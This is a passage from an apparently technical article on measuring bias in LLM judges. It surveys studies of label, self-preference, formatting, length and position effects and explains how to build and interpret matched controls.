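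The main limit of both studies is how the judges received the filename. Popov used OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models but removes the names of uploaded files, so he wrote the filename into the prompt, above the text. A small exploratory check suggests that this matters. With the exam answer in the prompt through OpenRouter, Claude's average rose from 3.56 under the neutral filename to 4.25 under its own family's label. When Popov ran Claude Sonnet inside Anthropic's own software, the corresponding averages were 5.57 and 5.58 with the text in the prompt, and 4.77 and 4.49 with an uploaded file.

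The same label raised the score by 0.69 points, left it unchanged or lowered it by 0.28, depending on how it was delivered. This result comes from one document and one judge, but it is a good reason to deliver labels in a control exactly as the real pipeline would. Popov also asked only about writing quality and chose his labels ad hoc, so other names and grading criteria could give different results.

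### Separating the label from the text

If every label is true, a judge that scores its own work higher may be responding to the label or to the text. A crossed design separates the two effects by showing each text under both true and false labels. Chae, Kim and colleagues used this design with ten judges in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. The average scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows.

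| True author | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

If the researchers had used only true labels, they would have seen scores of 4.92 and 4.48 and might have concluded that judges prefer their own work. The label accounts for 0.42 or 0.43 points (comparing across rows), and the true author for at most 0.02 (comparing down columns).

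The judges scored sets of story ingredients. Each of the ten models repeatedly chose 20 ingredients from a fixed pool of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. No model wrote anything, so the selections had no writing style that a judge could recognise. The labels were "your own selection" and "another language model". Neither names a company, so reputation could not affect the scores.

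For each judge, the researchers picked 40 pairs of selections that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. Each pair had one selection by the judge and one by another model. The judge then scored every selection three times under each label. The same selections scored higher on all four criteria when labeled as the judge's own, by 0.29 points for coherence, 0.32 for how much the story was worth telling, 0.53 for originality and 0.57 for how well the ingredients depended on one another.

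This matching makes the label effect convincing, but because of it, the tiny effect of the true author is not evidence that the judges were fair. If a judge had overrated its own selections in the first round, the researchers would have paired them with better selections by other models that had received the same scores. The pairs would still have looked equal to that judge in the second round.

The rises of 0.29 to 0.57 are differences between scores under the two labels, not increases over unlabelled scores. Compared with their earlier unlabelled scores, six of the ten judges scored selections higher with the self-label and lower with the other label. For Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only the increase was reliable, and for GPT-5.5, only the decrease. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels, though the drop was smaller with the self-label. A control without a neutral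 condition would not have shown these differences between judges.

Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, after another model had rewritten them all in a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the self-label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but it lowered feasibility by 0.12. The label's effect therefore depended on the criterion. The judges may associate their own work with bolder but less practical ideas, although the experiment did not test this.

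Popov's second study was also crossed, since all 90 texts appeared under every label. All three judges scored texts lower under LLM labels than under human names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points. Texts from a judge's own model family scored only 0.02 points higher under that family's label than under rival labels when GPT and Claude were judging, and 0.16 points higher when Gemini was. This effect is smaller than Chae and colleagues', plausibly because a filename such as "from Claude" works as a self-label only if the judge connects the name with itself, while the words "your own selection" are unambiguous.

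### Why earlier studies found larger effects

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) found that real model names had a large effect on LLM judges. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one blog post each for ten titles. The same models then voted for the best post and rated all the posts, with no labels, true labels or one of two sets of false labels. Claude gave its own posts 60% of its votes when they were labelled correctly but 18% when they carried Gemini's name. Gemini gave its own posts 45% of its votes without labels but 11% with true labels.

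Across all conditions, labels moved votes by up to 50 percentage points but ratings by no more than 12. Votes exaggerate small biases because a label that adds 0.2 points to a post worth 8.0 can switch every vote away from a post worth 8.1. Saraf and colleagues changed all three labels at once, so a post could gain votes because its own label improved or because a competitor's got worse. They don't report significance tests or the number of repeats, and with only ten titles, the largest shifts are probably overestimates.

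The biggest effects come from a study of contested opinions, *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025, *Science Advances*). Four models rated 4,800 statements on 24 political, social and health topics under ten descriptions of the source, producing 192,000 ratings. According to the preprint, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by 6.2 percentage points on average and by 24.4 points on international politics. One statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty got 85% agreement when attributed to "a person" and 0% when attributed to "a person from China".

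DeepSeek's explanation for the 0% was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. It had apparently switched from assessing the argument to assessing whether the opinion suited its author. The judges in this study rated how much they agreed with a statement, which makes this interpretation of the task easier than a question about writing quality would. Calling the author an LLM had a much smaller effect, less than one percentage point in either direction for every judge.

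The table puts the studies on a common footing by expressing each shift as a share of the scale's full range.

| Study | What the judge rated | Labels compared | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popov, first study | Writing quality | LLM against neutral and Sergey | 1–2% on average |
| Chae and colleagues | Story ingredients | Own against another model's | 7% on average |
| Chae and colleagues | Research proposals, overall | Own against another model's | 2% on average |
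| Saraf and colleagues | Blog posts | Model names against no label | Up to 12% |
| Germani and Spitale | Agreement with opinions | Person from China against no source | 6% on average for DeepSeek |

These figures don't show that judges have become less biased since 2025, because the tasks, labels and models all changed. The 12% is also a maximum, and Popov's maximum for a single document was almost as large, at 0.85 points. Label effects seem to be smaller when there is plenty in the text for the judge to assess.

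### Self-preference that needs no label

A judge may also favour text from its own model family without being told who wrote it. Label swaps can't detect this. Adding a bonus $g(x)$ for the familiar style of text $x$ to the earlier score equation gives

$$s = q + b(\text{label}) + g(x) + \varepsilon$$

The text is the same under every label, so the effects of its style and quality on the score cancel out. A judge that favours the style of its own model family in every comparison can therefore still pass a label-swap control.

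Popov's second study measured both effects with the same judges and texts.

| Judge | Effect of own label instead of a rival's, on own family's texts | Self-preference under the neutral filename |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.02 | +0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.02 | −0.28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.16 | +0.55 |

The last column compares the score that a judge gave its own family's texts with the score expected from the judge's strictness and the texts' quality. Suppose a judge is usually one point stricter than the others, and the other judges give its family's texts an average of 6.5. The expected score is then 5.5, and an actual score of 5.9 would mean a self-preference of +0.4. Popov estimated strictness and quality only from the scores that judges gave other families' texts, so self-preference could not distort the expected score.

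When the texts had no label, GPT and Gemini favoured their own families' writing, and Claude marked its own family's writing down. These effects were several times larger than the effects of attaching the judges' own labels to a text.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own text, can be explained in at least two ways that don't require a name on the text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Wataoka and colleagues propose that judges prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it.

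Counting how often a judge prefers its own answers can overstate self-preference bias, since a strong model may prefer its answers because they are better. In their first experiment, Chae and colleagues had the ten judges score all 300 story selections without labels. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, GPT-5.5 0.86 higher and Claude Opus 4.7 0.51 higher, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 lower and Qwen3.6-35B 0.90 lower. Kimi favored its own selections most, but this may not reflect bias, because nearly every other judge also gave them high scores.

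When the researchers allowed for each judge's strictness and each model's skill at selecting, they estimated an average self-preference of 0.18 points, about the same as the average of the ten raw gaps. The estimate fell to 0.003 only after they dropped two judges that gave most selections one of two neighbouring scores. When they refitted the model with all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them, they again found no significant average effect. But the variation between judges was large, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points depending on the criterion, so individual judges could be considerably biased even if the average is near zero. The selections also had no writing style, so the result is weak evidence about judges that respond to style.

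### Holding the answer fixed and changing the judge

A better test keeps the answer the same and compares the judge from its own family with outside judges. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. The same eight models then ranked all the answers to each question, in random order and without names. For each answer, the researchers calculated

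$$D = \text{average rank from the seven outside judges} - \text{rank from its own model}$$

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive number means that a model ranked its own answer higher than the other models did. All eight models did this, by an average of 1.22 places in a list of eight.

| Judge | Own answer beats a competitor | Places gained from own judge | Score gained from own judge, 0–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
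| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | +0.32 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 5 would look like the most biased judge from the first column alone, but only because it wrote the best answers, which the outside judges also ranked first. Qwen would look the least biased because its answers were the weakest in the group, but it still ranked them slightly higher than the other judges did. The last column doesn't account for how strict each judge is. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the outside judges did, yet ranked them more than two places higher.

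Holding the answer fixed rules out differences in answer quality, but it doesn't show that the outside judges are right. A model may give more weight to thorough sourcing than its competitors do, both when it writes answers and when it scores them. Whether that is a bias or a defensible standard depends on physicians' judgment, and the physician review was incomplete. Each model also answered each question only once, and the main ranking was run only once.

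Not every evaluation finds this pattern. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, checked whether its judges were more lenient towards models from their own families and found no strong sign of it.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

A matched control can also separate self-preference from quality. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 20 models to 100 everyday questions. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other on a 10-point scale. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal answers from other models, with each pair shown in both orders.

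The measure of self-preference is

$$\beta = P(\text{own answer wins in both orders}) - P(\text{chosen third-party answer wins in both orders})$$

The second term is a baseline from equal pairs in which neither answer is the judge's own. It is needed because, if position affects some verdicts, even an impartial judge won't pick its own answer in both orders in exactly half of the pairs. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in both orders 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its self-preference was +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most negative self-preference, −0.229 (19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%).

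Eight of the 20 judges significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three had no significant bias. Some of these results mean little. Llama-3.2-3B had almost no measured self-preference (−0.001), but it picked its own answer in both orders only 0.7% of the time, and the chosen third-party answer just as rarely. It also did no better than guessing on a positive control with clearly unequal answers. Of the 13 judges that got at least 80% right on that control, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08, and three fell in between.

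Errors by the two scoring models can make the matched pairs unequal. Three human experts grouped 1,000 answers chosen to be hard to separate, and their groupings agreed with the automatic classification for 79.8% of the pairs. The baseline also leaves some other biases in place. If a judge favors long answers and also writes them, it will pick its own more often than a typical third-party answer, and the formula will count this as self-preference.

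A judge can also appear to prefer its own answers because it can't solve the problem. A model that gets a maths question wrong may find its own faulty reasoning convincing, but it might accept the same reasoning from any other model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this with a baseline from models of similar ability. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the correction removed 98.8% of the measured self-preference on average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a clear signal of self-preference remained for most of the 11 models.

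The studies support self-preference in particular judges more strongly than in LLM judges generally. GPT and Gemini models favoured their own families in both Popov's study and Ansari and colleagues'. The Claude Sonnet models were less consistent. Versions 4.5 and 5.5 marked their own family down in tests by Yang and colleagues and by Popov, while version 5 ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did but scored them slightly lower.

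### What hiding the name leaves in place

The simplest remedy for identity bias is to hide the author. The developer should remove model names from the prompt, along with phrases such as "your previous answer", which label the text as the judge's own. Filenames should be replaced with neutral ones and metadata stripped from documents. A neutral filename can still affect the score, as it did with Claude in Popov's study, but if every text has the same one, it no longer favours a named author.

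Some evaluations can't hide the source because the grading criteria depend on it. A press release about Germani and Spitale's study, distributed by the German science news service idw, recommends running the same question with and without the source and treating a changed result as a warning. It also suggests asking for separate scores on points such as evidence and logic, to focus the judge on the content.

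Hiding names does little to reduce self-preference that works through style. Ansari and colleagues tested this on 200 of their medical questions. Judges placed their own answers 1.24 places higher than outside judges did when names were hidden and 1.15 places higher when names were shown, a small reduction of 0.09 places (95% interval 0.04 to 0.15). This is compatible with the strong effect of self-labels on story ingredients, because the medical judges compared eight full answers side by side, and the labels named specific models, whose reputations could lead a judge to rank its own answer lower.

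Changing the prompt sometimes reduces self-preference. Removing the grading criteria left the medical judges' self-preference at 1.26 places. Yang and colleagues had four biased judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%.

Using judges from model families that are not being compared is more dependable. If that isn't possible, the developer can use several judges and leave out each model's verdicts on its own answers. A mixed panel without this exclusion is not enough, because some judges favour themselves much more than others. Across all eight medical judges, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average rank of 4.30 and Claude Sonnet 5 had 4.39. Without each model's own verdicts, the averages become about 4.67 and 4.47, and Claude moves ahead. Even then, GPT-5.6 Terra is judging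 answers from Sol, which belongs to the same family.

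## Changing the wording while keeping the content

Exact duplicates and label swaps can't test for wording bias. The evaluator needs a matched control, a pair of different texts that are equal in the quality being judged. A computer can confirm such a match for short programs, but people have to confirm it for prose.

### How to build a matched control

Suppose the developer comparing X and Y notices that X uses far more bullet points and suspects that the judge favours them. The developer could test this as follows.

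1. Write down the quality that the judge should assess, such as accuracy and completeness, and the feature that should not affect it, here bullet points.
2. Take about 100 real answers and make a second version of each that differs only in that feature. A language model can do the rewriting, but preferably not the judge itself, which might favour its own style.
3. Check the edit mechanically. Count the words, and list the facts, numbers and caveats in both versions to make sure that none has appeared or disappeared.
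4. Ask at least two people whether the versions are equal on the written criterion. Show them the versions in random order, and don't tell them how the judge voted. Repair or drop the pairs that they consider unequal.
5. Show the remaining pairs to the judge in both orders, so that a preference for a slot can't look like a preference for bullet points.
6. Add some pairs in which the edit really does lower the quality, as a positive control.

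The people in step 4 must not see the judge's verdicts. If they did, they could find a reason to call a pair unequal whenever the judge preferred one side, and dropping those pairs would remove the evidence of bias.

The checks are necessary because rewriting models often get the edit wrong. When Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 answers, 16 came out shorter than the originals. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that generates edited responses and lets people accept, change or reject each one. In one test, a model had to edit records of multi-step tasks so that each broke a rule, and reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 records.

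### When an edit changes the quality

An exact copy of a response is always as good as the original, but an edited version may be better or worse. Bullet points can make a recipe easier to follow but spoil a letter of condolence. A longer explanation may include a step that a beginner needs. Even changing the indentation, which leaves every word in place, can change what some code does.

A preference for one version is a bias only relative to a stated criterion, as with the edits that Chen and colleagues tested. A judge checking facts should treat the plain recipe and the bulleted one equally, but a judge assessing which is more useful to a cook may be right to prefer the bullets.

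The reviewers' question should match this criterion. "Are these two answers equally accurate and complete?" tests directly whether the content matches. "Which do you prefer?" is harder to interpret, because an even split could mean that no reviewer cares about the difference or that half of them strongly prefer each version.

### The signed bias score

Soumik built a set of 375 pairs that includes controls for formatting and length.

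| Type of pair | Number | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Identical answers | 50 | Tie |
| Markdown against plain prose, in both orders | 100 | Tie |
| Short answer against a padded version | 50 | Tie |
| Complete answer against a truncated version | 25 | Complete answer |
| Answers by two different models | 150 | Tie |

Chatbots make heavy use of Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. The pairs of answers by different models are the weakest controls because, as Soumik acknowledges, they may differ in real quality.

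For the pairs that should tie, he extends his position score to other features:

$$b = P(\text{prefers target}) - P(\text{prefers other})$$

The target is the version that a biased judge would be expected to favour, such as the one with markdown. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no overall preference. On a sample of 30 formatting pairs, Llama 3.3-70B chose markdown 22 times, chose prose once and declared seven ties:

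$$b = \frac{22}{30} - \frac{1}{30} = 0.70$$

Both judges chose markdown on 73% of the pairs, but Llama almost never preferred prose. A judge that chose markdown 22 times and prose eight times would score only 0.47.

### Markdown against plain prose

Four of the five judges strongly favoured markdown. The scores in the table average both orders, so position bias can't explain them.

| Judge | All topics | Mathematics | Factual questions | Creative writing |
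|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.80 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.70 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | +0.40 | −0.45 |

GPT-4o looks almost neutral on average only because it favoured markdown in some topics and prose in others. A developer testing only creative writing questions can expect a considerable bias towards prose. Each topic has only ten questions, so the figures for single topics are rough.

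These preferences could reflect a real advantage, since headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read. To check this, Soumik and one volunteer read 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would prefer to read and use. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, an average of 57%. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%.

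This evidence is useful, but the sample is very small. The two annotators made 60 choices between them, so the 95% interval for the human share is roughly 44% to 70%. Three judges are clearly above that range, while Llama's 73% is only just outside it. The comparison is a little unfair to the humans because they always made a choice, whereas Llama tied on seven pairs and picked markdown in 22 of the other 23.

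One of the two annotators also knew what the test was for, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about as often as two people choosing at random would. A third person picked the first response every time, and Soumik left those answers out. Because the order was random, markdown came first in about half of the pairs, which limited how much always picking the first response could skew the results.

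The overall preference for markdown is therefore probably a bias in at least three of these judges. The preference is strongest in mathematics, but 30 pairs are too few to compare people and judges topic by topic, so it is unclear whether it is a bias there. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how large the bias is in current judges.

Prompting for step-by-step reasoning lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. The combined prompt that brought Claude closest to human votes on MT-Bench raised its markdown score slightly, to 0.73, so better agreement with people on real answers doesn't guarantee less wording bias.

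Soumik recommends either converting all answers to one format before judging or telling the judge to ignore formatting. Converting them is sensible if the criterion covers only content. But if users will see the formatted answers, conversion also removes something the evaluation should measure.

### Padded answers and truncated answers

Longer answers are often better, so Soumik used two tests of length. In the padded pairs, a model expanded answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts, so length should not matter. In the truncated pairs, a script cut complete answers, which averaged 485 words, to about 40% of their length, so the longer version is better.

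| Judge | Score on padded pairs | Complete answer chosen over truncated one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

A positive score means the judge favoured the longer version. These figures correct an earlier analysis in which Soumik confused the first slot with the longer answer and concluded that all five judges preferred concise answers. His list of main findings still includes that claim, but the corrected results contradict it.

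With 50 pairs and few ties, the standard error of a score is about 0.13 or 0.14. The preference for longer answers is clear for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro and borderline for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The slight preferences of GPT-4o and Claude for shorter answers could easily be due to chance.

The two tests together can produce several patterns.

| Padded pairs | Truncated pairs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
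| Prefers longer | Prefers complete | The judge favours length, and may or may not also notice content |
| No preference | Prefers complete | The judge responds to content and ignores length |
| Prefers shorter | Prefers complete | The judge dislikes filler but values completeness |
| No preference | No preference | The judge notices neither length nor missing content |
| Prefers shorter | Prefers truncated | The judge favours short answers even when they leave something out |

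Llama and the two Gemini models fit the first row, which is ambiguous. Soumik argues that their success on truncated pairs shows they respond to more than length, but a judge that only counted words would also choose every complete answer.

The earlier model of a forced choice shows what is missing. Suppose the judge picks the longer answer whenever

$$(q_{\text{long}} - q_{\text{short}}) + b_{\text{length}} > 0$$

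In padded pairs, the two answers are about equal in quality, so the verdict shows the sign of the length bonus $b_{\text{length}}$. In truncated pairs, the longer answer is also the better one, so quality and a positive length bonus both favor it. To separate the two effects, the evaluator needs pairs in which the longer answer is worse, such as a long answer with a wrong calculation and a short correct one.

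The 16 failed expansions also make the result harder to interpret. In those pairs the original answer is the longer text, so choosing it doesn't show a preference for padding. Soumik kept these pairs and scored every pair by its actual lengths.

A judge's length preference can change with the prompt. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's score on padded pairs rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06.

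### Editing one answer and judging again

CALM, a framework introduced in *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), starts with a pair of answers in which one is better. The judge compares the pair, the evaluator changes something that should not matter, and the judge compares it again. The edit only has to leave the better answer better, which is much easier than making two answers equal.

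Ye and colleagues tested six judges from 2024 or earlier for twelve biases, using this method for most of the biases. They measured a robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the edit, and a consistency rate, the share that stay the same when the judge sees the original pair again. The table shows the results for two edits to the wording of answers to mathematics and science questions. One padded the worse answer, and the other rewrote an answer in an emotional tone.

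| Judge | Unchanged after padding | Unchanged after emotional rewrite | Unchanged on plain repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.7% | 69.9% | 99.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 95.2% | 66.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 65.3% | 99.0% |
| ChatGPT | 90.0% | 80.4% | 99.8% |
| GLM-4 | 88.7% | 67.9% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2 | 88.4% | 65.1% | 99.4% |

Emotional tone affected every judge much more than padding did. Accuracy usually fell when the better answer became emotional and rose when the worse one did, so the judges generally preferred a neutral tone. Some judges avoided wordy answers, while others favoured them.

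The last column is essential because a judge can change its verdict even when the answers stay the same. On a second set of questions, GPT-4-Turbo kept 84.6% of its verdicts after a fake citation was added to one answer, and only 85.6% when nothing had changed. Almost all of the apparent bias, which seemed to affect 15% of comparisons, could therefore be noise.

This method can miss a bias when one answer is far better than the other, because a small effect won't reverse the verdict. Ye and colleagues suggest this is one reason the effects were larger on their second set, where the answers were closer in quality.

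### Why the unedited answer needs a score too

Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges on four benchmarks. They changed the layout of the responses (extra blank lines, spaces or indentation), paraphrased them, or made them longer or shorter. The main result is that no judge was reliable on all four benchmarks. They also concluded that layout changes reduced the judges' reliability more than wording changes did, which would be worrying because layout changes don't alter any words.

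The averages over the four judges don't support that second conclusion well. Persuade is a set of student essays scored from 1 to 6, while on HarmBench and FORTRESS the judges give a yes-or-no verdict on harmful content.

| Test | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, repeated | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout, range of three edits | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
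| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |

The percentages show how often a judge's score matched the expected one, so a judge that was always one point too strict would get 0% on every row, even if no edit affected its scores. On Persuade, the judges matched the expected score for only 37.5% of unedited essays, so their low match rates after layout changes are not evidence that layout caused the errors. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing lowered the match rates much more than layout changes did. The HarmBench results fit the conclusion best, but each test used only about ten responses per judge, so a single response could change a judge's match rate by up to ten percentage points.

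The tool's edits can still make a good control if the evaluator compares each judge's scores for the original and edited responses, then subtracts the changes that occur when the judge scores the same response again.

### Newer judges tested cue by cue

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reran most of CALM's tests and made that subtraction. They define the excess as

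$$E = \text{consistency rate} - \text{robustness rate}$$

For GPT-4-Turbo in the CALM results, the excess is $0.856 - 0.846 = 0.01$ for fake citations and $0.990 - 0.915 = 0.075$ for padding. A judge counted as biased on a test only if the whole 95% interval for the excess was above 0.05.

They compared seven LLM judges, five of them from 2026, with eight typed decision models. A typed decision model returns a probability for each allowed answer, such as A or B, and writes no text. At the median, an LLM judge from 2026 cost 37 times as much per judgment as a typed decision model.

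CALM pads only the worse answer. A judge biased against padding then rates that answer even lower, so its verdict stays the same and it appears robust. Lukassen and colleagues' most useful change to CALM was to pad the better answer too. In this test, all five of the 2026 LLM judges were biased against padding, as were three of the typed decision models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older judge, had rewarded padding.

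Fake citations produced the same asymmetry. The typical typed decision model chose the better answer 66% of the time when neither answer had a citation, 81% when the worse answer had one and 41% when the better answer had one. A control that added citations only to worse answers would have made these models look more accurate. The citations were invented and some were implausible, so distrusting them may have been reasonable.

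The released CALM data had other flaws. The better answer always came first, as in the original version of JudgeSense, and many of the fake citations belonged to other questions. The researchers shuffled the answers and generated new citations.

Emotional tone had the largest effect on the typed decision models. When the better answer had a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The 2026 LLM judges were also biased on this test, and Lukassen and colleagues found no sign that judges had improved on it since 2024.

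Some of this may not be bias. Both answers in each pair were correct and differed mainly in clarity and coherence, which an emotional rewrite can easily damage. In one example, the angry version of an answer about car prices gives the correct total but scolds the reader for needing an explanation. Some rewrites changed the verdict of almost every LLM judge and others changed almost no verdicts, so differences between the rewrites may matter more than differences between the judges. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that only human judgments of the same pairs could settle this, and they did not collect any.

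Adding a sentence can change a judge's verdict regardless of the sentence's content. Notes that gave one assistant a minority identity changed about 3 in 100 of the typed decision models' verdicts beyond noise, but a note calling the assistant a software engineer changed about 4 in 100. Without the neutral note for comparison, the first figure might have looked like a small prejudice.

Close decisions were the easiest to change. In most tests, the edits reversed 30% of the verdicts that a typed decision model had given with a probability below 0.6, and 3% of those above 0.9. An evaluator could send the uncertain cases to a second judge, but this would miss some reversals, because giving the better answer an emotional tone or a citation reversed confident verdicts too.

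### Correcting for length after the judging

An evaluator can try to remove length bias from the results instead of testing for it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this for AlpacaEval, whose judge at the time was GPT-4 Turbo. The same model also supplied the baseline answers, so its standard win rate was 50% by definition. Telling it to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate to 64.3%, while telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

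Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. In simplified form, the probability that model $m$ beats the baseline on instruction $x$ is

$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta L}{\sigma}\right) + \psi_m \gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's general strength, $\Delta L$ is how much longer its answer is, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference and $\phi_m$ is the estimated effect of length. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function limits the effect of very large differences in length. The researchers get the corrected win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over all instructions.

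Suppose a model is exactly as strong as the baseline, its answer is one standard deviation longer, and $\phi_m$ is 1. If we leave out the instruction term, the predicted chance of a win is $\text{logistic}(0.76)$, or 68%. If we also leave out the length term, it is 50%.

The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with human votes in Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for that improvement was only moderate ($p = 0.07$).

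If a model writes longer answers when it has more to say, the regression attributes part of its real advantage to length, and the correction removes it. The correction can also inflate a win rate. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and kept mainly the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to short length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% uncorrected to 25.9%. A penalty on large length effects reduced this to 12.2%.

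A single length correction also can't fit judges with opposite preferences. On Soumik's padded pairs, Llama scored +0.44 and Claude −0.12. If an evaluator estimates the length effect from a judge that rewards long answers and uses that estimate to correct a judge that marks them down, a model with long answers would lose points in both the verdicts and the correction.

This objection is strong against a fixed length penalty but weaker against the regression itself, because an evaluator can refit the regression to each judge's verdicts. For a judge that prefers short answers, $\phi_m$ should be negative, and the correction would raise the win rate of a model with longer answers. A correction estimated in 2024 could easily have the wrong sign for the 2026 judges that marked down padded answers.

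Even a refitted correction needs a matched control beside it, because the regression captures everything that correlates with length, including useful detail. Padded pairs show how a judge treats extra words that add nothing. A judge could penalize padding and still have a positive $\phi_m$, in which case the correction might remove a preference that the evaluator wants to keep.

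## What a failed control does to the main result

A failed control casts doubt on one model's lead over another only if the feature that sways the judge differs between the models. Otherwise, the bias affects both models' scores equally and cancels out.

An evaluator can equalise the order of the answers and the names in the prompt. Formatting and length are harder to equalise because they come from the models. Soumik's judges preferred markdown much more strongly than they preferred either position when the two answers were identical, and two models will rarely use the same amount of markdown. A bias can also affect one comparison and not another. If models X and Y both write bullet points and a third writes plain prose, a judge that rewards bullet points may still rank X against Y correctly while overrating both against the third.

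| Control outcome | Does the feature differ between X and Y? | What the evaluator may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, and the interval excludes any bias large enough to matter | Yes or no | This bias does not explain the main result |
| Failed | No | The bias did not create the lead, but the lead may look smaller than it is |
| Failed | Yes | The lead may be the bias, so the evaluator should remove the feature and run the comparison again |
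| Inconclusive | No | The bias, if there is one, did not create the lead |
| Inconclusive | Yes | Nothing yet, because the bias could be zero or large enough to explain the lead |
| Positive control failed | Yes or no | A result near 50% is not evidence that the models are equally good |

The "No" rows assume that the bias is about equally strong for both models. The first row also requires a control that resembles the main comparison, and a control that uses only identical responses rarely does.

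### When X always comes first

Suppose X's answer always comes first and wins 56% of 400 forced choices. On its own, this looks like a modest but real lead, 2.4 standard errors above 50%. The developer then runs 200 pairs of identical answers, and the first slot wins 55% of them.

The slot could therefore account for 5 of the 6 points. The remaining excess and its standard error are

$$0.56 - 0.55 = 0.01, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{400} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{200}} \approx 0.043$$

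An excess of 1 point with a standard error of 4.3 gives a 95% interval from about −7 to +9 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a 7-point lead for Y to a 9-point lead for X. The evaluation therefore shows neither that X is better nor that the models are equally good.

More duplicates wouldn't help much. Even with an unlimited number, the standard error would only fall to 2.5 points, because the 400 real comparisons contribute that much by themselves. The developer would do better to use the next 400 calls to judge the same pairs with Y first. X and Y would then appear in each slot equally often, and the developer wouldn't need to subtract anything.

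### What subtraction assumes

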